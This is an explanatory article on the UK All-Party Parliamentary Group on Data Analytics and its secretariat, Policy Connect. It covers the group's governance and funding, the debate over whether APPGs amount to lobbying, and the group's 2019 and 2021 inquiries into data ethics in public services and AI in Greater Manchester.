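# Policy Connect and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics

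## How the group was founded, run and paid for

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics is an informal group of British MPs and peers interested in how governments and companies use data. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, started it in 2016. Policy Connect, a not-for-profit think tank in London, organises its meetings and publishes its reports, including three on the ethics and regulation of data and artificial intelligence that came out in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The group was no longer on Parliament's list after the 2024 general election, but returned in April 2026 as the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data and Emerging Technologies.

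The group has no official powers. Outside organisations, including some companies that make money from data, pay for its staff. The weight its reports deserve depends partly on how this arrangement works.

### What an all-party group is

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) at Westminster cover subjects from carbon monoxide to wrestling. Sky News' *UK informal groups of MPs given 20m from external organisations since 2019* (2023) counted 746 of them, more than there were MPs. When the data group began, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015) required a group to be open to every member of both Houses and to have at least four officers, the MPs or peers whom its members elect to lead it. The chair and at least one other officer had to be MPs. One officer had to come from the governing party and one from the main opposition.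 A group had to meet at least twice a year, with a quorum of five parliamentarians.

A group that follows the rules gets a place on the register, Parliament's published list of APPGs, which shows each group's officers and the money and services it receives from outside. The group may also call itself parliamentary and use a version of the portcullis emblem.

Unlike an APPG, a select committee is appointed by the House, which gives it clerks and expects the government to reply to its reports. The Committee on Standards, which oversees the rules on MPs' conduct, can order any MP to appear before it and hand over documents, as its report *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) sets out. An APPG can only invite people to appear, and ministers don't have to answer its reports. The Commissioner's guide therefore tells groups to avoid any confusion with select committees, and every APPG report must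 carry a notice that neither House has approved it. Chris Bryant, then chair of the Committee on Standards, still worried in January 2022 that the public would mistake an APPG report for a select committee report, since both come from "some MPs" (Committee on Standards, *Oral evidence*, 2022).

Bryant also said at that hearing that MPs' own offices administer the vast majority of APPGs. The data group is among the minority with an outside secretariat, meaning staff who book rooms, find speakers, keep minutes and draft reports.

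### Policy Connect

Two MPs, Barry Sheerman of Labour and John Butcher of the Conservatives, founded the organisation in 1995, according to Policy Connect's *Barry Sheerman*. It was first called Networking for Industry, and its job was to hold together four parliamentary groups that had grown out of an interest in manufacturing. In 2007 it took its present name and began to act as a think tank with its own research, according to Policy Connect's history of its first 30 years. It has since continued both to service groups of politicians and to write policy reports.

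*Who Are We?* describes Policy Connect as a social enterprise funded by annual subscriptions and time-limited sponsorships. Policy Connect's *2023/2024 Due Diligence Checklist* reports about 120 supporting organisations from industry, universities and charities, and seven APPGs. In January 2023, Sky News had reported ten groups and ranked Policy Connect first among providers of APPG services by monetary value.

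The case for such a provider is mostly that it saves MPs time. Natascha Engel, a former Labour MP who had become Policy Connect's chief executive the day before the 2022 hearing, told the committee that MPs who had to do this administration themselves would have little time for anything else.

### Founding and early work

The group first appeared on the register on 3 June 2016, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Analytics APPG*, a page that compiles the group's past entries. It launched in Parliament on 31 October. Zeichner had entered the Commons only the year before. He had worked in IT and represented a city full of technology companies whose managers and staff were anxious about Brexit. In early 2017 he told DataIQ, a trade publication for the data industry, that legislation struggles to keep up with technology and that an MP at a technical event often knows less than anyone else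 in the room. He also recalled that a large membership organisation where he once worked had considered linking its records to members' Facebook and Twitter accounts. He and his colleagues dropped the idea because he doubted the members would want it.

Zeichner wrote in his article for the launch, *Big data is a big deal and it's here to stay*, that the group would look at how businesses and public services could get more from large data sets, what safeguards personal data needed, and where Britain would find enough people with the skills. He quoted a projection of £216 billion for the economy and 58,000 new jobs. He also called the existing regulation outdated because the Data Protection Act was from 1998.

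The first officers came from most of the parties at Westminster. Cambridge Network's *New Big Data group launches in Parliament* lists Zeichner, Stephen Timms and Lord Knight of Weymouth for Labour, Matt Warman and Ben Howlett for the Conservatives, Lord Oates for the Liberal Democrats and Calum Kerr for the Scottish National Party. The Earl of Erroll and Lord Sutherland of Houndwood were crossbenchers, peers who belong to no party. Zeichner told DataIQ he was determined not to let one side of the debate capture the group, and the guest list for the first evening did include more than one side. On it were Rolls-Royce, the chip designer ARM, comparethemarket.com, the credit-checking company Experian and academics from Cambridge and Imperial College, along with Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, which campaign against surveillance.

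Much of the early work concerned Brexit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to apply from May 2018, and Britain had just voted to leave the EU. On 12 December 2016 Zeichner led an adjournment debate on the issue, a short debate at the end of the Commons day that closes without a vote. Big Brother Watch's *The Digital Economy Bill and GDPR debated in parliament* (2016) recommended the debate to the organisation's supporters. Parallel Parliament's *EU Data Protection Rules* (2016) records the minister, Matt Hancock, replying that he and Zeichner wanted to go in a similar direction on data protection. Zeichner told DataIQ that Hancock had skilfully avoided some of the questions.

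Three papers followed in the autumn of 2017, all in the research list on Policy Connect's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics*. The first, on data protection after Brexit, is dated 12 October. Parallel Parliament's *Leaving the EU* (2017) records that Zeichner spoke in a Commons debate on that subject the same day, so Policy Connect probably timed the paper for the debate. If so, it illustrates the influence an APPG can have, since the group cannot make a minister respond but its chair can use its material in a Commons speech. A paper on facial recognition came out on 24 October and a summary of an event on data in financial technology on 30 November.

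The group continued to hold small meetings by invitation. Policy Connect's *2023/2024 Activity Summary* (2024) lists the third inquiry, roundtables on generative AI in university assessment and on AI and the climate, and a panel on how public bodies use automated decisions.

### Officers, lapse and return

Zeichner has been the chair throughout. The other officers changed slowly, and the peers tended to stay longer than the MPs. According to Parallel Parliament, whose dates seem to follow editions of the register, Warman and Howlett had left by May 2017. Oates stayed until April 2023 and Knight until March 2024. Timms and Erroll also stayed until March 2024, each with a break. Lee Rowley, a Conservative MP, and Darren Jones, a Labour MP, were vice-chairs from July 2019 to April 2023. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, joined in September 2017 and became co-chair in June 2021, as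 Policy Connect's *APGDA holds AGM and decides direction for the year ahead* (2021) reports. The records differ on when the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones became an officer. The register lists him from May 2022, while Policy Connect's activity summary puts his election in May 2023.

The group had seven officers by early 2024, but new rules had just set the maximum at four. At the annual meeting on 13 March, the members elected Zeichner, Holmes, Clement-Jones and Barry Sheerman (Policy Connect, *Registering the Result of an Annual General Meeting (AGM)*, 2024). Sheerman's election was a little awkward because officers are supposed to direct the secretariat, and he had co-founded Policy Connect, which supplied it.

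Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024 for the general election, and according to a notice on Policy Connect's old page for the group, APPGs must not be active until 17 July. Groups have to elect officers and register again after every general election, and this one did not. Parallel Parliament found it missing from the register of 2 January 2025 and marked it as possibly defunct.

Neither the register nor Policy Connect's page for the group gives a reason for the lapse. Zeichner was a minister for most of the gap, serving at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs from July 2024 to September 2025, according to the Politics.co.uk profile *Daniel Zeichner*. The rules now describe APPGs as open to "non-government Members", and Sheerman had retired from Parliament at the election, so the group had lost the only two MPs among its officers. That loss may have caused the lapse, though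 another MP could have taken the chair.

The group returned within months of Zeichner leaving office. Policy Connect's new term as secretariat began on 10 February 2026, and the group entered the register under its new name on 13 April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026). Zeichner is chair again. The other officers named are Holmes and Tristan Osborne, the Labour MP for Chatham and Aylesford; the page gives the number of officers as four but names only three. Policy Connect's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data and Emerging Technologies* lists 20 parliamentarians as members, the minimum under the current rules. Nine are Labour and six Conservative, with one Liberal Democrat, one Scottish National Party MP and three peers of no party. Knight and Clement-Jones are members but no longer officers. Since October 2025 Zeichner has also sat on the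 Commons science, innovation and technology committee, which has formal powers that the group lacks.

### Who decides what the group says

Policy Connect's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics Code of Governance* (2017) sets out the group's internal rules. Under the code, the officers set the agenda and hold executive authority. Outside organisations can pay an annual fee to become associate members, who are invited to all the group's meetings and may advise the officers, but only parliamentarians vote. Associates may pay extra to sponsor research or an event, but the code forbids any editorial influence in exchange. Policy Connect handles the money, has its accounts audited and answers to a scrutiny committee chaired by parliamentarians. It seems to use much the same code for its other groups, since one clause on subscriptions still has the placeholder "[NAME]" where this group's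 name should be.

The code does not specify who has final control over the text of a report. According to a transparency statement on Policy Connect's page for the group, the officers set the agenda and activities, and Policy Connect "has full editorial control" over the resulting outputs, including reports. But Engel told the Committee on Standards in 2022 that the MPs have editorial control over any report. Her successor, Claudia Jaksch, told Sky News a year later that editorial control "rests firmly with the parliamentary members of each APPG".

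These statements conflict. Perhaps the staff write the reports and the officers read and approve them, so both statements are partly right. But an APPG's report must carry a notice that the views in it are those of the group, and if the secretariat controls the text, those views originate with the secretariat. Lord Pickles, who chaired the committee that vets former ministers' new jobs, told Sky News that, in general, readers need to know whether a report gives the views of members of Parliament or of lobbyists. For the data group, the written statement is more reliable, because it is specific to this group and Policy Connect has kept the wording through the change of name. The three inquiries are therefore best read as Policy Connect's work on an agenda that politicians chose.

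### Who pays

A few companies gave the group cash at the start. Parallel Parliament lists £2,500 from the Institute of Environmental Analytics in September 2016, £5,000 each from Experian and BGL Group in October, and £4,957 from the software company Fuzzy Logix in March 2017. Experian gave its money less than four weeks before the group's launch, which it was due to attend. The page lists no later cash gifts, only benefits in kind, meaning the value of the secretariat's work.

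Parallel Parliament gives only the lower end of the band for each of these values, such as £69,001. The Commissioner's guide tells groups to register benefits in kind in bands of £1,500, and its list of bands includes every one of the figures. The form that Policy Connect filled in after the March 2024 meeting gives the full band, "£75,001 – £76,500", where Parallel Parliament has £75,001. *APPG Register Changes* (2026), mySociety's comparison of two editions of the register, still shows values "in bands of £1,500". The table gives the full bands.

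| Period | Secretariat support | Some of the funders named |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2016 | £9,001–£10,500 | none |
| July 2017 to July 2018 | £69,001–£70,500 | none |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | £70,501–£72,000 | none |
| July 2019 to July 2020 | £58,501–£60,000 | none |
| February 2020 to February 2021 | £43,501–£45,000 | Visa, Deloitte, Market Research Society |
| February 2021 to February 2022 | £48,001–£49,500 | Equifax, Visa, Open University |
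| February 2022 to February 2023 | £72,001–£73,500 | Equifax, Deloitte, EY, Zurich |
| February 2023 to February 2024 | £72,001–£73,500 | Bright Data, EY, Zurich, Jisc |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | £75,001–£76,500 | Microsoft, Zurich, Manchester Metropolitan University |
| February 2026 to February 2027 | £37,501–£39,000 | ACCA, Open Data Institute, Zurich |

Two of the periods overlap in 2020, so the figures in the column can't be added to give a total. The revived group has about half the funding it had before the election, and its three funders are the accountancy body ACCA, the Open Data Institute and an insurer. Unlike most of the other funders, ACCA and the Open Data Institute appear in nearly every available annual list.

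Up to July 2019 the register entries list only Policy Connect. From February 2020 they also list the organisations that fund the group through it, but not how much each one pays. At the 2022 hearing, Michael Maguire, a lay member of the Committee on Standards, picked a name at random from Policy Connect's website, Manchester Metropolitan University, which had given more than £60,000, and asked which APPG the money supported. Engel conceded that the website did not show this, because all the fees are pooled. The register lists the university as a funder of the data group for three of the years above.

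Engel defended pooling the money as a safeguard, arguing that if no funder pays for a particular group, no funder can dominate it. That argument is reasonable when a dozen organisations contribute, as they did in 2022, but weaker when three do. Pooling also prevents outsiders from checking whether one funder dominates.

### The objection that APPGs are a cover for lobbying

Zeichner faced this objection within months of the launch, after press coverage had put Policy Connect under scrutiny. He told DataIQ that APPGs have to register and obey rules, and that he had not seen any problems with the groups he had been involved in. The point about rules carries some weight, but a chairman's account of his own groups would not persuade anybody who was already worried.

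Policy Connect is on the Register of Consultant Lobbyists, which British law requires firms to sign if they contact ministers or top civil servants about policy on behalf of paying clients. Sky News found that it had signed in 2017 and had declared more than 440 clients since. Policy Connect says that it writes to ministers to invite them to events and meetings or to send them research, and that it does not represent its funders' business interests. That may well be accurate, as being on the register shows that a firm contacted ministers but gives little indication of what it asked for.

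In 2022 Sir Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative member of the Committee on Standards, asked Engel why it was not cash for access if funders were presumably more involved with an APPG than they would be if they gave nothing. Engel answered that anyone can attend, that all-party groups have public galleries, and that those who pay £175 a year get the same service as those who pay far more. But she had also said that the fee depends partly on how much engagement an organisation wants, and later in the same hearing Bryant observed that APPG events are by invitation.

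The data group's own programme gives some support to each side. Bright Data, EY and Zurich all funded the group in 2023 and had speakers at its events that year. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body often critical of how companies and governments use AI, also had speakers that year, and the group held its January 2024 panel jointly with the Public Law Project, a legal charity that challenges government decisions. Neither is among the funders on the register, so organisations clearly do not have to pay to speak. Under the code, subscribers get a standing invitation to every meeting, a modest form of paid access, whereas critics have to wait to be asked.

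Other critics have objected to the same model in other groups. DeSmog's *Revealed* (2023), an article on think tanks funded by oil and gas money, included the carbon monoxide group, which had received up to £120,000 in benefits from Policy Connect. mySociety's *WhoFundsThem Update* (2025) accepted that paid membership is a practical way to share costs but said it can "look a lot like cash for access", citing a group for the events industry that charged £1,500 plus VAT.

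Parliament has since tightened the rules on APPGs. The Committee on Standards warned that the groups could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", and on 19 July 2023 ministers asked the Commons to approve its proposals with effect from 16 October, according to Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023). The House agreed, and the rules applied in full from the start of the 2024 Parliament, according to The Bench Report's podcast episode *UK Parliament*. A group now needs at least 20 members and exactly four officers, and no MP may be an officer of more than six groups. For groups that receive more than £1,500 a year from outside, the committee also proposed an annual report, a larger quorum at the annual meeting and shared liability among officers for breaches of the rules. Foreign governments may no longer provide or fund a secretariat, as Charles Walker MP confirmed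 in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2024).

Under the new rules, the data group's papers from 2023–24 include a list of the year's events and a checklist, signed by an officer, on which Policy Connect declares that it has no foreign government money. The reform still allows outside organisations to act as secretariats. The committee had raised tougher options in 2022, but the government objected to any ban on outside secretariats, and by 2023 the committee had found little support for one in either House. Some of the activity may be moving elsewhere. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that the number of "policy liaison groups", which do much the same work as APPGs without the transparency rules, had doubled in about a year.

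## The 2018–19 inquiry into data ethics in public services

For its first two years the group published only short papers. In July 2018 Policy Connect began planning an inquiry, a longer study with a steering group, evidence sessions and a final report. Its subject was what public services, and the companies that work for them, owe the people whose data they use. *Trust, Transparency & Tech* came out on 21 May 2019 (the group's 2021 report wrongly gives October 2019).

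The government had recently created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), announced in the 2017 Budget, to advise on data and AI and identify gaps in regulation. The CDEI would not regulate anything itself. The inquiry's organisers hoped to influence its remit, according to Policy Connect's *Technology and Data Ethics Inquiry Terms of Reference for Inquiry*. They thought they were unlikely to recommend new Acts of Parliament, but kept open the option of a regulator with legal powers. They said others had already covered how to build trust, so they would look at what happens after an organisation breaks it and where people can then go for redress.

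### Who took part

Labour MP Darren Jones and Conservative MP Lee Rowley co-chaired the inquiry. Policy Connect (2019) lists the other six members of the steering group in a briefing for journalists. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing, were both at Oxford. Jonathan Shaw was Policy Connect's chief executive. The other three came from the consultancy Deloitte, the accountancy body ACCA and Jisc, which runs the computer network for British universities.

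Deloitte and Jisc were also the inquiry's sponsors, according to Policy Connect's *Taming the new Wild West*. The group's code bans editorial influence, but both sponsors had a say in practice, because under the terms of reference the steering group chose whom to invite and discussed the final draft. Deloitte also sent staff to all four evidence sessions. There is little sign that either sponsor skewed the result. After the education session, Phil Richards of Jisc suggested that a statutory code could borrow from Jisc's code of practice, but the recommendations do not include this idea.

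The inquiry received 30 written submissions and held its sessions in Parliament, with between 10 and 14 participants listed for each.

| Session | Date | Some of the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 November 2018 | Civitas Learning, DefendDigitalMe, Department for Education, CDEI |
| Autonomous vehicles | 4 December 2018 | Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, Transport for London, CDEI |
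| Healthcare | 8 January 2019 | NHS England, medConfidential, Smith & Nephew |
| Policing | 15 January 2019 | Liberty, Royal United Services Institute, Chorus Intelligence, CDEI |

Critics attended most of the four evidence sessions. They included DefendDigitalMe, which campaigns on children's data, medConfidential, which campaigns on the privacy of medical records, and the civil liberties group Liberty. The CDEI sent someone to three of the sessions.

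### What the participants disagreed about

At the education session, some participants complained that universities collect data on students without their informed consent. Policy Connect's *Data and Technology Ethics Inquiry education roundtable* describes one case in which a university revealed a person's disability to others. Other participants thought that codes of practice and the public interest were sufficient justification. The Association for Learning Technology (ALT), which sent a trustee and later submitted written evidence, questioned whether colleges could judge the validity of their decisions about students when these rested on opaque algorithms.

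In the healthcare session, many participants rejected a system in which patients would manage and approve the data available to the NHS, because they thought it too complex and likely to put people off. Some preferred implied consent, where the NHS assumes patients agree as long as it explains clearly what it does with the data. But they also agreed, as Policy Connect noted afterwards, that the public's trust in the NHS did not extend to private companies that might profit from patients' records.

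The session on autonomous vehicles began with the trolley problem, the thought experiment about causing one death to prevent several. Participants generally felt that it gets too much attention and were more interested in who writes the rules for how cars will behave on public streets. Policy Connect reported that one participant pointed out that companies treat these algorithms as intellectual property and do not share them freely.

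The sharpest disagreement was over policing. Boyd Mulvey, chief executive of the software company Chorus, argued that police should use all available data to prevent crime, and said forces had been mapping crime for over a century. Hannah Couchman of Liberty replied that predictive tools can entrench existing discrimination. She also warned of "automation bias", where officers defer to a program even when its data or assumptions are flawed. Alexander Babuta of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, complained that central government gave forces too little guidance.

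Although both co-chairs considered this subject the most controversial, the list of participants includes a seller of the software and several critics but no police force, and so nobody who used the software on duty. The organisers acknowledged in Policy Connect's *Data and Technology Ethics Inquiry policing roundtable* that forces had not taken an active part, and said they would look for more evidence.

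### The licence to operate

Five of the nine recommendations make up what Policy Connect called a public services "licence to operate", a set of ethical conditions for anyone who provides a public service. The conditions would also cover private companies, such as a firm that sells a police force a tool for scoring people by how likely they are to commit a crime.

Before using the product, the force would carry out an ethical assessment that considered the public's views. Policy Connect wanted this done when a service is designed. That is difficult with a finished product, because the firm has already chosen the data and the method, and the force can only decide how its officers use the scores.

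Both the force and the firm would then have to follow the principles behind the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask public bodies for information they hold. A person with a high score would have a right to an explanation, in plain terms, of the factors the tool had used in their case. They could also complain and seek redress, and someone at the top of each organisation would be accountable. Policy Connect suggested widening the job of the data protection officer, who checks that an organisation obeys data protection law, and updating the responsibilities of company directors.

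Under the remaining condition, the Home Office would check whether its existing arrangements gave every force a coherent ethics framework that regulators could enforce. If necessary, it would set up an independent data ethics board to advise.

It is sensible to apply the duties to whoever provides the service, because freedom of information law does not generally cover private contractors. A police force that buys its scoring from a contractor may not hold the details that a citizen asks for. The conditions also depend on each other, because an explanation is not much use to someone who has nowhere to complain.

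"Licence" is a misleading word for all this, though, because nobody would issue it or be able to take it away. In the terms of reference, the phrase meant public acceptance, which an industry can lose. Policy Connect (2019) reported that participants at a follow-up meeting in September 2019 preferred broad principles to prescriptive rules. A force that ignored a principle would face no obvious penalty unless its regulator took an interest. Public purchasing would give more control over suppliers, since a force can refuse to buy a tool whose maker won't explain it. Policy Connect mentioned procurement in its briefing but left it out of the nine recommendations. Only part of one recommendation dealt with redress, which was supposed to be the inquiry's special subject.

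### The CDEI and Parliament

Two recommendations were about the CDEI's work plan. In the first, Policy Connect wanted the Centre to develop a sign, perhaps a kitemark like the one on safety-tested products, to show people when they are dealing with a machine or when a machine has made a decision. The sign would be compulsory in higher-risk public services. The Centre would also write guidance on responsible trials of technologies such as facial recognition, and find a way to mark autonomous vehicles for other road users, like the "P" plate some new drivers display. The second recommendation was for a full review of consent, including a model of "assumed public consent for common good".

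The last two recommendations concerned Parliament. Policy Connect expected the CDEI to become a statutory body, one that an Act of Parliament creates and ministers cannot abolish on their own. It wanted that Act to require the CDEI to submit its annual report to select committee scrutiny. It also asked Parliament to "consider the need for" a single select committee covering privacy and data.

The press release turned this cautious wording into a call for a "tough" new scrutiny committee. The trade association techUK disagreed. In a response in WiredGov's *APPG on Data Analytics launch new Trust, Transparency and Tech report* (2019), its associate director Sue Daley supported better explanations of AI decisions but wanted all the existing committees to take up the subject. That would keep questions about hospital data with MPs who know about hospitals, but the committees could easily miss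 a problem that crosses departments, such as one supplier selling the same faulty method to hospitals and police forces.

### Does assumed consent fit with citizen control?

Shaw said at publication that government could lead the way in "empowering citizens" to know where their data is used. Assumed consent seems to be the opposite of empowerment, since somebody else does the consenting. But the licence to operate offered little control anyway. It would let people find out what happens to their data, ask for reasons and complain, but not refuse.

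Policy Connect's *Technology and Data Ethics Inquiry Call for Evidence* asks whether "social consent" can replace individual consent. There is a fair case for this in health care, because large data sets help the NHS plan services and develop treatments, and asking patients' permission for every use would wear them out.

"Consent" is still the wrong name, because under the GDPR consent requires a clear affirmative act. Public bodies can use data without consent on another legal ground, a task in the public interest. It is also hard to assume that the public accepts systems few people know about. Policy Connect's own briefing cites a 2018 YouGov survey for the RSA, a charity, in which only 32% of people knew that AI was used for decision-making in general and only 9% knew about automated decision systems in criminal justice.

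The argument from health care doesn't apply well to the police, either. Patients have some reason to expect a benefit from sharing their data, while people with high crime scores can mostly expect police attention. Policy Connect asked only for a review, and told the Centre to consider informed as well as implied consent, so the problem is more with how it framed the question than with the policy. The recommendation does not mention whether people could opt out, which would make the most difference.

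### What an explanation can deliver

By 2019, a UK Commons select committee had already recommended in *Algorithms in decision-making* that automated decisions be explained, with as much transparency as possible. The GDPR also gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. The inquiry's proposal was broader because it would also cover decisions in which an algorithm advises a person.

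How much a supplier can explain depends on the model. Any supplier can list the information that goes into a tool, such as age, postcode and past arrests. If the tool adds up points, the supplier can also say how many each item contributed. An opaque model may combine hundreds of items in ways that even its developers cannot follow. They can still test it, for example by changing only the postcode and seeing whether the score changes. This estimates how the model behaves in cases similar to one person's, but it does not show how the model produced the score, and two testing methods can rank the same factors differently.

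Even a rough explanation could help the person in the police example. They might discover that the tool had counted somebody else's arrest, or that their address had raised the score. But their case alone could not show whether the tool is accurate or treats one ethnic group worse than another, because that requires comparing results across many people. Policy Connect promised a right to know that decisions "are not influenced by algorithmic bias". A right to explanation can't provide that assurance, which would require independent testing of the whole system. The nine recommendations do not include such testing.

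### How far the co-chairs agreed

Jones and Rowley both put their names to the report, but they emphasised different points in Policy Connect's press release. Rowley said that government "may have a role to play", but that society had to work through the difficult questions first. He hoped the report would start a wide debate. Jones wanted the government to show leadership and build in safety and privacy from the start. He said the inquiry recommended that the CDEI implement a single ethical framework for all public bodies and for private firms providing publicly funded services.

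That goes further than the recommendations, which leave departments to check their own arrangements, with advisory boards "where necessary" that could link to the CDEI. The CDEI was itself an advisory body and had no power to impose a framework. The disagreement was mostly over whether government should act before or after a public debate, and the report avoided settling it by using conditional wording. In the education session, Rowley and Jones had both been sceptical about the technology. Rowley asked whether universities needed the data and whether they might use it to cut costs, while Jones worried that staff would act on flawed recommendations.

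### What became of the CDEI

Policy Connect kept pressing for legislation. Shaw raised it at the follow-up meeting. In a blog post apparently written for the 2019 election campaign, Shaw urged every party to put the CDEI on a statutory footing and called for a "dedicated Select Committee for Data". Policy Connect repeated the CDEI request in its response to the government's National Data Strategy.

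No Act followed, but the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021 and had published 12 reports by then, according to its own figures. One of them, in July 2020, dealt with public trust in data sharing, a subject close to but not the same as the consent review that Policy Connect had wanted.

In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, calls it a directorate supporting the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A minister later said that the remit had not changed with the name, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

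Less than a year later, in January 2025, the department closed the unit and divided the unit's work among three teams, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), explained. The Government Digital Service took over algorithmic transparency, the AI Opportunities Unit took over work on checking AI systems, and the Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes. In July 2026 the government abolished the department and split its responsibilities between other ministries, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026).

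The inquiry was right about the risk, because ministers could rename the Centre and then break it up without asking Parliament. Statutory status would have required them to hold a vote there first, though it would not have guaranteed the Centre a budget or influence.

### The transparency standard

The government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies use this template to describe an algorithmic tool, what they use it for and how it affects decisions, and the completed records go into a public collection. The collection held 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website.

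Policy Connect claimed some of the credit for the standard. In *Government introduces first draft algorithmic transparency standard*, it called the standard a key recommendation of its 2019 and 2021 reports and said that a member of its staff had proposed the idea at roundtables held by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). She may well have helped, but the nine recommendations of 2019 include only a general proposal to extend freedom of information principles, not a transparency standard. The CDEI had called for a mandatory transparency duty on public bodies in late 2020, after reviewing bias in algorithms, and the select committee had asked for transparency before the inquiry started. The record shows at most that the group was one of several bodies in favour.

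The standard also covers only part of what the inquiry wanted. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, it is compulsory for government departments and for public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public, but only recommended elsewhere in the public sector. The scheme was built for central government, so the police force in the example could probably decline to take part. If it did fill in a record, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* would let it withhold details that might prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests. Each exemption is reasonable, but together they could cover most of what a person with a high score would want to know. A record also describes the tool in general, so it cannot explain an individual decision.

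### The 2025 Act

The rules on individual decisions have changed too, mostly in the other direction. The GDPR used to prohibit significant decisions made solely by automated means, unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract required it or a law authorised it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule with effect from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

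Organisations must now let people make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision, as the law firm Pinsent Masons sets out. They must also give people information about it. This duty to inform is the nearest thing in the Act to the right to explanation, but all four safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. For example, if a university's software recommends removing a student from a course, and a tutor considers the case properly and agrees, the safeguards do not apply. Under the 2019 proposal, the student would still get an explanation. If the tutor merely clicks "approve", the automation bias that Couchman described, the university may have to argue about what "meaningful" means. Police work falls under separate data protection rules for law enforcement, so these articles would not govern the crime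 scores.

The rules on complaints have moved closer to what the inquiry wanted. A requirement for organisations to have a data protection complaints procedure was due to begin on 19 June 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Digital Watch reported in *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). No evidence links either change to the 2019 report.

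Others are still making much the same case about policing. *AI in policing*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, proposes an independent body that would set standards for police technology in statutory codes, including for tools that forces buy from private companies.

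## The 2020–21 inquiry into data and AI in Greater Manchester

Policy Connect aimed most of its 2019 recommendations at ministers and Parliament. In its second inquiry, it turned to local government and examined national policy on data and AI through the case of Greater Manchester. The region has about 2.8 million people and ten councils, which run some services jointly through the Greater Manchester Combined Authority. *Our Place Our Data* (Tindale and Muirhead, 2021) set out the findings in March 2021.

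### Who took part

The inquiry ran from June to December 2020. Manchester Metropolitan University sponsored it and helped hold two roundtables, on 11 June and 7 July. Policy Connect then carried out interviews, including one with the credit-checking company Equifax. It also drew on two other parliamentary events later that year, about patient data and about trust in algorithms.

The roundtable lists have 18 and 17 names, including officials from the combined authority and the CDEI, and staff from IBM, Accenture, Visa and the BBC. Although the report is subtitled "Involving Local People in Data and AI Based Recovery", neither list includes anyone from the ten councils, any members of the public, or any campaign groups like Liberty or medConfidential, which had supplied much of the criticism in 2018–19.

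The university that sponsored the inquiry also supplied much of its evidence. University staff joined both roundtables, and two of the four case studies describe the university's own projects. One recommendation is that local authorities plan their use of AI with local universities. The university stood to gain from this recommendation, though the advice may still be sound.

### The case for local trust

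Tindale and Muirhead argue that people will accept AI in public services only if they trust whoever holds their data. People trust local institutions, such as their GP, more than national ones, and when they trust an institution they tend to trust the tools it uses. They therefore recommend that public bodies talk to people about data locally, and that local areas lead on strategy with support from central government.

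The evidence that people distrust central government is fairly good. In a survey by the Open Data Institute in November 2019, only 30% of respondents trusted central government to use their personal data ethically. In summer 2020, after Covid-19 had stopped exams, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades partly from each school's past results. Many pupils got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the government abandoned the results. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", and within weeks an MP used the same phrase about a formula for housing numbers. In January 2021 the education secretary promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms.

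It is much harder to show that people trust local bodies more. Tindale and Muirhead give no figure for councils to compare with the 30%. Their highest figures are about health. In a 2019 British Heart Foundation study, 85% were happy for doctors to use anonymised data in diagnosis, and in a CDEI poll published in February 2021, 65% were comfortable with the NHS and other healthcare providers sharing their data. But the NHS is a national institution, so these answers may show only that people trust medicine. Half of the CDEI poll's respondents wanted to engage with their council on how it uses data in decisions, which is a sign of interest more than trust. Their common worries included whether councils would use data securely or effectively.

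Better evidence was available. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in *Ethical data governance at the GMCA* (2021), quotes its own earlier research, in which 52% trusted local authorities a fair amount or a great deal to personalise content responsibly. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because the questions were different. In 2018, the combined authority had also surveyed about 1,000 people on the use of data. Tindale and Muirhead don't use that survey, although it came from the region they were studying.

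The idea that trust in an institution carries over to its tools came from the December 2020 event on algorithms, but some of the inquiry's other evidence counts against it. One participant suggested that people would be surprised if the fire service did not already know where the most vulnerable households were, but suspicious if it wanted medical data. The institution is the same in both cases, but people's reactions depend on the data and the reason for using it. Greater Manchester Police, a local institution, supported a facial recognition trial that monitored visitors to the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre, for six months. The trial stopped after allegations that it lacked legal oversight. Tindale and Muirhead think it went wrong because nobody had involved the public at the start.

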